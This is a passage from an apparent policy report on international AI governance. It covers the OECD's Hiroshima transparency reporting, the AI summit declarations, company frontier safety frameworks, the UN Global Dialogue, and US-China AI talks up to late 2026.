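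The OECD (2025) was more favourable, announcing in a press release for its analysis of the first 20 reports that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more secure. The analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, surveys what companies wrote about themselves, so it can show which practices they consider worth claiming but not whether they carry them out. For example, according to the OECD's summary of the paper, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models reported thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Many organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks.

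Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, mainly Japanese companies and four American ones, and then held a consultation meeting, as Bogen and colleagues recount. According to the OECD, some companies took part in the reporting to show that they followed international norms, and others to prepare for regulation or reassure clients. The companies objected when the Tokyo researchers suggested ranking or scoring the reports.

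The OECD reports that participants fear a ranking would put honest companies at a disadvantage. It might well do so while nobody checks the answers, because a company that admitted a weakness could fall behind one that hid it. But without any way to compare reports, a careful company gains little from publishing. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist closer comparison because it would expose their gaps.

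### Two answers to one question

OpenAI and Anthropic published their first reports on 15 April 2025. One question in the reports was whether the companies share information about AI incidents with others and report incidents to the public.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the company discloses information "when appropriate" and lists four ways it may do so. It may contact customers, partners or researchers directly, make legally required disclosures, publish posts about incidents with a broader impact, or take part in voluntary schemes such as sharing red-teaming results. OpenAI decides how much to disclose by balancing transparency against security and confidentiality.

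In one answer, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website. It adds that Anthropic, as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI.

According to their reports, both companies have ways of passing on news of an incident. Anthropic's answer is shorter, but its claim is easier to check because other members of the forum would know whether the agreement exists. OpenAI says elsewhere in its report that it also works with the forum, but it does not mention the forum in this answer. The reports therefore do not show whether the companies handle incidents differently or only describe their practices differently.

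Neither answer reveals how many incidents the company had, what it counts as an incident, how soon it would tell anyone, or whether it would warn a foreign government. The question did not require any of this. A company could truthfully write "when appropriate" whether it shared nearly everything or almost nothing.

The pages a report links to can also change after it is submitted. Anthropic's April 2025 report sent readers to a section of the company's website called "Responsible Scaling Policy", the name of its rules for managing catastrophic risk. When Anthropic updated the site in July 2026, the section had become "Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework". Anyone who follows the 2025 report's directions today will read revised text. The OECD checks that links work when a company submits its report, but the company remains free to change the linked pages.

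### Version 2.0 and the second round

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). It wanted to simplify reporting, especially for small and medium-sized firms, and to cover newer technology. Microsoft, which files reports itself, says it worked on the informal task force that developed the new version (IT Brief Australia).

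The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups. Organisations first state whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy them, and can concentrate on the questions that suit their role. For much of the rest they tick boxes and add short explanations. Some of the new questions are more pointed than the old ones:

- who has the authority to release a model, and what evidence that person needs
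- how the organisation sets thresholds for severe risks, a practice that some developers had already promised at the Seoul summit in 2024
- whether a national AI safety or security institute takes part in testing
- which groups can receive incident reports, and whether they always have access or only in some cases
- what controls the organisation places on AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision

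Tick-boxes let readers count how many developers claim a given practice, which partly addresses the complaint that reports are hard to compare. They also make claims easier to make, since a company can tick "isolated and secure test environments" without explaining how good the isolation is. The new form should draw out more about incidents than the old question did, because companies must describe the type of information they share, though they still do not have to say how many incidents occurred.

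By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026.

| Country of the reporting organisation | Reports published in 2025 | Reports published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark, Israel | 1 each | 0 |
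| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| United Kingdom, Italy | 0 | 0 |
| China (not eligible) | 0 | 0 |

National sponsorship seems to affect how many of a country's organisations report. Japan, which started the process, supplied the most reports in the first year. France supplied none until 2026, when it held the G7 presidency and launched version 2.0 in Paris. No organisation based in Britain or Italy, which are also G7 members, has reported.

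Most of the growth in participation has come from organizations outside frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google reported again in 2026. The newcomers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Their participation fits the OECD's aim of broadening the scheme but adds little information about the most capable models.

The OECD named about 55 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0, but only about 20 of them had a new report online by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French model developer Mistral were among those that did not. The OECD's rules require participants to report every year, but nine of the 25 organisations from 2025 had gone more than 12 months without doing so.

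The OECD's next review will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD had apparently not published that review by early December, so the 2025 paper is still its only analysis of the reports.

### The argument over flexibility

Critics object that a company can describe how it manages risks without stating what those risks are. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) call the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They want companies to name the AI risks they face and link each safeguard to the risk it addresses. Otherwise, outsiders may not be able to tell whether any safeguard on a long list addresses the most serious risk.

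The researchers studied companies in general, taking the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including any Hiroshima reports they found, and checked them for acknowledgement of any of 24 types of AI risk. Thirty-two of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend.

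Those last two figures may make frontier developers look worse than they are. Only 15 companies in the sample develop general-purpose AI, and the sample left out several leading developers because they were not publicly traded. The researchers also excluded model cards, where a developer is most likely to discuss a model's dangerous abilities. But the criticism of the questionnaire does not depend on the survey. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire requires companies to explain how they set thresholds for severe risk, but examples of situations in which their own systems could pose such a risk are optional.

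Defenders of the framework reply that looser questions bring in more participants. A small consultancy and a developer of frontier models could not sensibly fill in the same detailed form, and Bogen and colleagues accept that rigid questions might be irrelevant or misleading for some companies. They also warn that asking for too much detail could drive smaller firms away. According to IT-Online, Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, argued at the launch of version 2.0 that broad participation would help firms of all sizes adopt AI.

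They also reply that companies learn from writing the reports. Several participants told the OECD that the work clarified who was responsible for what and got engineers, lawyers and executives talking to one another. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* also presents this as part of the scheme's value. The benefit is plausible, but the evidence consists of accounts from participants who chose to join. Outsiders such as foreign governments also could not tell from a vague report whether writing it had helped the firm manage its risks better.

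The defence is more convincing for the scheme as a whole than for its treatment of frontier developers. OpenAI and Google do not need the allowances that a ten-person firm needs, and version 2.0 already sorts organisations by role. The OECD could therefore require model developers to name their most serious risks without requiring the same of a school. Some developers might then leave, because participation is voluntary.

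Saeri and colleagues expect voluntary reporting on AI to be an early stage, as it was for climate change. Companies first published emissions data in inconsistent formats, then adopted a common framework, and later faced legal requirements. When Britain made listed companies publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. This supports mandatory reporting but doesn't show that the voluntary stage changed what companies did. Some US states have already begun to require reporting on AI.

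### What a foreign government could infer

The G7 designed these reports to promote AI development "based on democratic values", not to reassure a rival. Their most likely readers are customers, other companies and regulators. But the reports are public, so officials in Beijing can read them too.

The reports give some information about how American companies organise themselves. In its 2025 report, OpenAI said that it requires adequate safeguards before releasing a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability, and before continuing to develop one rated "Critical". It also named outside testers, including the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo. These statements deserve more weight than a claim to be "rigorous", because the named testers would know if they were false and could say so.

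The official would learn much less about what the models can do or whether a company follows its own rules under commercial pressure. The OECD bars organisations from including confidential or other sensitive information, and it does not redact what they submit. This rule spares companies the trade-off between openness and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, but only because the reports omit the information a rival would most want to see.

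A company's report is also weak evidence about its government's intentions. Even an accurate account of how OpenAI decides to release a product will not show how an intelligence agency plans to use the technology. The American government has not vouched for any of the answers, so it breaks no promise if one is false.

The official also cannot infer much when a company does not report. Silence suggests bad news only if the company could have proved good news, as Grossman and Milgrom assumed it could. The Hiroshima framework gives companies no way to prove their claims, so Meta's absence is poor evidence that its practices are worse than Microsoft's. American officials can infer even less from DeepSeek's absence, because DeepSeek is not allowed to take part. Beijing can therefore read about American laboratories without offering anything comparable through the scheme.

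Changes between yearly reports may be more informative. Sixteen organisations, probably including Google, have now reported in both 2025 and 2026. If a company described a safeguard in the first report and left it out of the second, a foreign analyst could ask why. The omission would be more credible evidence than a reassurance because the company had little to gain from it. The analyst would have to allow for the possibility that the new questionnaire no longer covered that safeguard. Where the 2025 answer was only a link, the comparison would also depend on whether someone had saved the old page.

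## Summit declarations and the UN Global Dialogue

Governments mostly speak jointly about frontier AI in declarations at the end of summits. They have held four AI summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Three times as many countries signed the declaration in New Delhi as at Bletchley, but severe risks from the most powerful models went from being the whole subject of the first summit to a minor subject by the fourth. In July 2026 the UN added a meeting open to every country, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

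### How a declaration is written

The host government drafts the declaration and sends it to the governments it has invited. Their officials cut or soften wording they dislike, and the host decides which changes to accept and how many signatures it is willing to lose. Officials have usually settled most of the wording by the time ministers arrive. Each government can then sign, refuse, or leave without comment.

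A host that wants everyone's signature has to accept the weakest wording that anyone insists on. Suppose 100 governments each have a limit on how strong a text they will sign, and the limits are spread evenly from 1 to 100. Then 51 governments would sign a text of strength 50, and 90 would sign one of strength 11. To win over the last ten, the host has to cut the strength to 1. Real texts don't vary only in overall strength. A government may object to a phrase about climate but accept firm language on testing, so drafters can trade one for the other. But each extra signature still tends to require some concession.

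Hosts often accept that trade-off because the number of signatures is the easiest measure of a summit's success. On the last scheduled day in New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was already "huge consensus" on the declaration and that officials were just trying to maximise the number of countries supporting it, Common Dreams reported. He hoped for more than 80.

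Governments took military AI off the Global Dialogue's agenda before its first meeting by changing the wording of the General Assembly resolution that created it. The draft that the UN circulated in June 2025 excluded military AI only from the scope of the resolution itself. The next draft, dated 17 July, extended the exclusion to the activities of the Dialogue and of a new scientific panel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the adopted text, kept the broader exclusion.

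Governments can also accept a text and put their own reading of it on record. After the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. According to the UN, its delegate said the group's "considerable flexibility" should not be mistaken for a compromise on its core priorities, including help with building AI capacity. The European Union praised the same text for the scientific panel's independence and the role it gave to groups outside government.

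The main follow-up to a summit declaration is the next summit. No standing body asks the signatories what they have done, and the next host can choose different topics.

### From severe risk to access

| Summit | Signatories of the broadest text | Who stayed out | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No participating government | Severe risks from frontier AI |
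| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Risk thresholds, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | US, UK | Access, sustainability and work |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the US and China | Neither leading AI power | Access, development and growth |

Britain kept the Bletchley summit small and its subject narrow. The declaration's signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and agreed to identify shared risks and develop policies to deal with them. They also accepted that national approaches might differ with each country's circumstances and laws, so almost no later policy could clearly contradict the declaration. China's signature was the summit's main diplomatic success. But on the second day a smaller group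 of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to work together on testing models before release.

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that treated safety, innovation and inclusion as equal goals. Ministers from a larger group went further on risk, agreeing to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement, for reasons that remain unclear.

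The Paris statement contained no thresholds. France, which hosted the summit with India as co-chair, had called it the AI Action Summit and invited many more countries. The statement's first priority was to make AI more accessible and narrow digital divides, and it listed "safe" among several adjectives for the AI that signatories wanted. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against heavy regulation. The United States did not sign, and Vance's speech suggests that it feared too much governance. Britain also did not sign, but for largely different reasons. Its government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

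The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, although its objections had not softened. The day before the declaration's release, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He urged other countries to seek what he called real AI sovereignty by building on American technology, as New India Abroad reported. The declaration was compatible with both positions. It relied on voluntary initiatives rather than a central authority, and it emphasised wider access to AI, which a country that sells AI has no reason to oppose.

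Companies also made new promises in New Delhi, but these were about sharing aggregated data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Participants still discussed severe risk on the sidelines of the summit. At one session, described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that states needed to coordinate on safety because harm from AI crosses borders.

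This change happened partly because most of the countries that joined after Bletchley do not build frontier models and worry more about getting access to them. Another reason is that the American government that signed at Bletchley had left office by the time of the Paris summit. Signatures also became less informative as the texts grew broader. A rival could learn almost nothing about American intentions from the US signature in New Delhi. The US refusal to sign in Paris annoyed allies, but it at least showed what Washington would not accept.

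### The Seoul promises as a test

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit, offer the best test of whether summit promises lead to action, because they set a deadline and required a public document. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit explaining how it looks for severe risks, at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable, and how it would stay below that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the threshold.

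*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published. The assessment was for SaferAI, a French non-profit. Six signatories had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, appear in neither group. Companies that missed the deadline, which fell at the Paris summit, faced no consequences.

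The summit very likely prompted some of the twelve frameworks, but not all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul meeting. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published in February 2025, the month of the deadline.

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for a firm promise than for a phrase like "we may consider". They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion.

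| Part of the framework | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods and frontier AI has had a few years. But a company could have scored three times the median by copying what its competitors had already put in writing, so the standard does not easily account for the whole shortfall. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

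Companies did worst on the most important promise, to stop if a risk becomes intolerable. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, and most left themselves discretion over major steps such as a pause. Several compared their risks with those of competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, others could follow without breaking their own rules. A company with such a framework could release almost any model, and outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken its commitment.

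xAI's case shows how little a framework may constrain the company that writes it. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. It released the model without a model card, despite having promised to share test results.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, and acknowledge that a careful company with a brief framework could score below a careless one with a long framework. Their scores also apply only to the versions they assessed, and companies keep revising their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version they had assessed.

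The Seoul commitments have had more force where legislators wrote similar requirements into law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Legislators might have found the idea without the summit, because three leading companies already had frameworks. But by the time they wrote these rules, a dozen companies had produced one, which made it hard to argue that the requirement was impractical. Vague wording remains a problem even under SB 53, since it is unclear what would violate a framework that promises little.

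### Military AI summits

A separate series of summits deals with the military uses of AI, which the four main summits largely avoided. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a somewhat more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

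Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research said that some governments had been uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies in A Coruña, even in a non-binding text. Her account fits the pattern that stronger texts attract fewer signatures, as does the vaguer New Delhi declaration, which attracted more than twice as many countries in the same month. The comparison is imperfect because the two declarations cover different subjects and relations between Washington and its European allies had worsened since 2024. Still, it gives little support to the idea that states will sign any non-binding text.

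### The UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly gave the Global Dialogue a wide mandate but few powers. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, to discuss cooperation on civilian AI. The listed topics include safe and trustworthy systems, human rights and open-source models. The Assembly also set two aims for the Dialogue, helping AI contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides, which made development central from the start.

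The United States was the only country to object when the UN launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025. Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance", which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* interpreted as scepticism even towards voluntary agreements. To prepare for the Dialogue, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the UN (2026).

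The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations outside government took part, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent working-level officials, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

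### Why it ended in a summary

Delegations did not negotiate a declaration in Geneva because the General Assembly had not asked them to. Under the resolution, the two co-chairs of each session write a summary, but only the second session's co-chairs have to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings". This postponed a difficult negotiation. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that week that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible" to find (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

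A summary isn't limited to wording that every government accepts, so the co-chairs can include views that some governments would have struck from a joint text. But no government has agreed to the summary, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that it carries less political weight for that reason. A government that dislikes a sentence can say that it was the co-chairs' opinion.

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18 pages on 8 September. They saw views converging in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

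- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its benefits against its risks and gain the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them will take sustained investment.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
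- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

A government could support all four without revealing anything about its own AI. None of them deals with thresholds for dangerous abilities, access for testers, or warnings about incidents. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

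Even the convergence on human rights may be partly the co-chairs' own reading. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), from the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, examined the national statements and found no mention of human rights in those of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all invoked human rights law. These omissions suggest that human rights were not a priority for many governments, but they do not prove opposition, since the speeches were short and Japan has backed human rights language on AI in the G7. The theme that recurred across the statements was access to the technology.

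### What participants criticised

Much of the criticism concerned the format. At a meeting of diplomats in February, the co-chairs had stressed that they wanted to avoid plenaries made up only of speeches, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). The programme did include moderated panels, but the transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows that on the second afternoon the chair was still working through national speakers left over from the first day. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups complained that they had few chances to engage directly with governments and that women and Indigenous Peoples were poorly represented. Participants at a follow-up meeting wanted to know how the organisers used the contributions they received, according to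 the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, argues that delegates avoided conflict by giving little attention to contentious subjects, such as mass surveillance, military uses and the power of large companies. The General Assembly had excluded military uses in advance, but not surveillance or corporate power. The United States and China both attended, but Komaitis found them reluctant to make collective commitments. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights organisation, told Komaitis that some major frontier developers had stayed away. Their absence matters for disclosure because those companies hold most of the information about frontier models that other countries lack.

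### Many members, little disclosure

So far, the broadest arrangements have produced the least information. The Seoul commitments, made by 20 companies, led to 12 documents specific enough for outsiders to grade, though the grades were poor, whereas the 163 delegations at the Global Dialogue gave national statements of position. This is partly because the General Assembly never asked delegations to disclose anything, and a wide membership makes such a request less likely. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first in the consultations before Geneva, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings. A country with no frontier developers also has nothing to report about frontier models, so any duty to disclose would fall on a handful of states, each of which can block a consensus.

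There is still a good case for holding these meetings. The UN's advisory body on AI found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance, so for many governments the Dialogue is the only forum where they can question the countries that build frontier AI. Several participants in a Brookings discussion in July 2026 described Geneva as the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence AI governance, though others found the proceedings abstract. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that the Dialogue cannot change the concentration of advanced chips and AI capabilities in the United States and China, but argues that other countries could strengthen their position by linking existing initiatives and agreeing on basic safety standards. Countries that buy AI have little leverage alone, but they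 might, for instance, all ask their suppliers for the same safety information.

Broad meetings such as the UN Dialogue, which both the United States and China still attend, also offer an alternative to rival blocs. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the Brookings discussion worried that such groups would split AI governance into two camps, but they also doubted that the UN could achieve much unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on specific problems.

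A universal forum may be most useful for agreeing on terms. The diplomats who met in February identified the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap. A common definition of a serious AI incident could be valuable even without inspections, and would be more useful than a fifth declaration of shared values.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be the first to attempt an agreed text. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to consult governments on common understandings about priorities for AI governance, which will give every delegation a chance to weaken the wording. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes this as the forum's central tension, because universal membership gives the forum legitimacy but makes agreement harder.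 The result will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027, when the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the Dialogue.

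## Official and unofficial talks between the United States and China

Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese officials held two confirmed rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva and New York, and their presidents discussed the subject at four summits. Scientists, scholars and former officials from the two countries have also been meeting, and have published more detailed texts than their governments have.

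### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Tarun Chhabra, a senior technology official on the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side at the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Unlike the two Americans, who specialised in technology, Yang managed relations with the United States.

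The two governments also seem to have wanted to discuss different things. The White House reported an exchange about AI safety and risk management, in which the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. In the Chinese account, carried in Bulgaria by 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай*, the two sides discussed technological risks, global governance and ways to support AI's development. China also objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. Neither government announced a date for a second round.

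Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with the agreement. The timing fits, but the two governments had many other contacts in those six months, so it is hard to isolate how much the talks contributed.

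The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could let AI interpret radar data, estimate how many missiles are approaching and recommend a response, and still comply as long as a person gives the order. A leader with a few minutes to decide might accept a false warning.

The promise was credible even though it was not enforceable, because neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. The United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Because the two sides' interests were so close, the statement probably changed little about what either would have done. It was more useful as a starting point. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia, and adding detailed rules for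 assessing and controlling risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, according to aisafetychina.

### The return to official talks

Official talks on AI risk then stopped until 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that China's foreign ministry confirmed this the following week. Bessent had already described the dialogue as a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested that the two countries should race to be safest and "check brakes before setting off", which points to a broader agenda than Bessent's.

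Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. In September he and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a discussion on AI in New York, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. They also discussed tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the "first dialogue", although Beijing had described the 2024 Geneva talks in much the same way. The ministry may have meant the first within the trade talks. Neither government presented the New York discussion as a continuation of the Geneva talks.

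Xi visited Washington later that week. The White House fact sheet on the new dialogue and incident channel, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, said that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and that the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But on 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still referred to an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

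### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue's topics included human control, testing models before release and warning of incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the channel agreed in September was working.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters there that he and Xi favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. On 20 November Bessent disclosed the two leaders' spoken understanding on military AI, and Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for the technology. Trump gave no details of the guardrails' contents or when officials would negotiate them, according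 to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The military understanding is harder to apply than the Lima statement. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, whereas a "major military operation" could mean a war, a campaign or a single large strike. It is unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation at the start or would have to confirm each attack, a question that Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises. The temptation to cheat is also stronger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Human approval takes time, so keeping the promise could prevent a military from acting as fast as it wants.

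It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI round promised for November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed it for "the 27th", presumably of November, and were preparing for it through the trade talks. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the AI round had taken place. UDN also differed from the White House in describing the September deadline as the fourth quarter, which would allow the meeting to slip into December.

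The Shenzhen summit might have been the promised exchange. After the September summit, The Korea Times suggested that the White House's deadline referred to the presidents' next meeting. But Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after that meeting, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. This is only weak evidence that Shenzhen was not the exchange, since Caixin may only have been repeating the September announcement. If Shenzhen was the exchange, the only published details are general remarks by the presidents and Bessent about guardrails and human control.

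Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. It would be their fourth meeting of 2026. As of early December, neither side had published an AI agreement for them to sign there.

### Comparing the two governments' accounts

| Meeting | What American officials reported | What Chinese officials reported |
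|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on safety and risk, with concerns about China's misuse of AI | Talks on risk, governance and development, with an objection to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Agreement to start a dialogue, with no stated scope |
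| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", an incident channel and an agreed new term | An "AI Dialogue" within the trade talks, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations, and "joint guardrails" | A call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The American and Chinese accounts agree on the Lima statement and on the creation of the dialogue and incident channel. On most other points, the American account is more specific. In 2026, many of its details came from remarks Trump or Bessent made to reporters, and no joint text supports them.

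The difference is clearest for Shenzhen. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Xi called on both countries to coordinate on safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presented this as Xi's request, not as an agreement, and did not mention military operations. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's account but much broader, since they could apply equally to a chatbot or a power grid.

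If Washington accused Beijing of letting AI run a major operation, Beijing could reply that it had never published a promise not to, whereas Beijing could quote Bessent's public statement against Washington. The American side has therefore constrained itself slightly more than it has constrained China, although a future administration could easily say that Bessent was only describing a conversation.

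Chinese officials may also have left things out for ordinary reasons. Governments write these accounts partly for their own citizens, and Beijing may not want to publicise a limit on its armed forces before working out what the limit would mean. The omission leaves Bessent's description of the agreement unconfirmed by China, but it doesn't show that Xi rejected the idea.

### What makes a round of talks work

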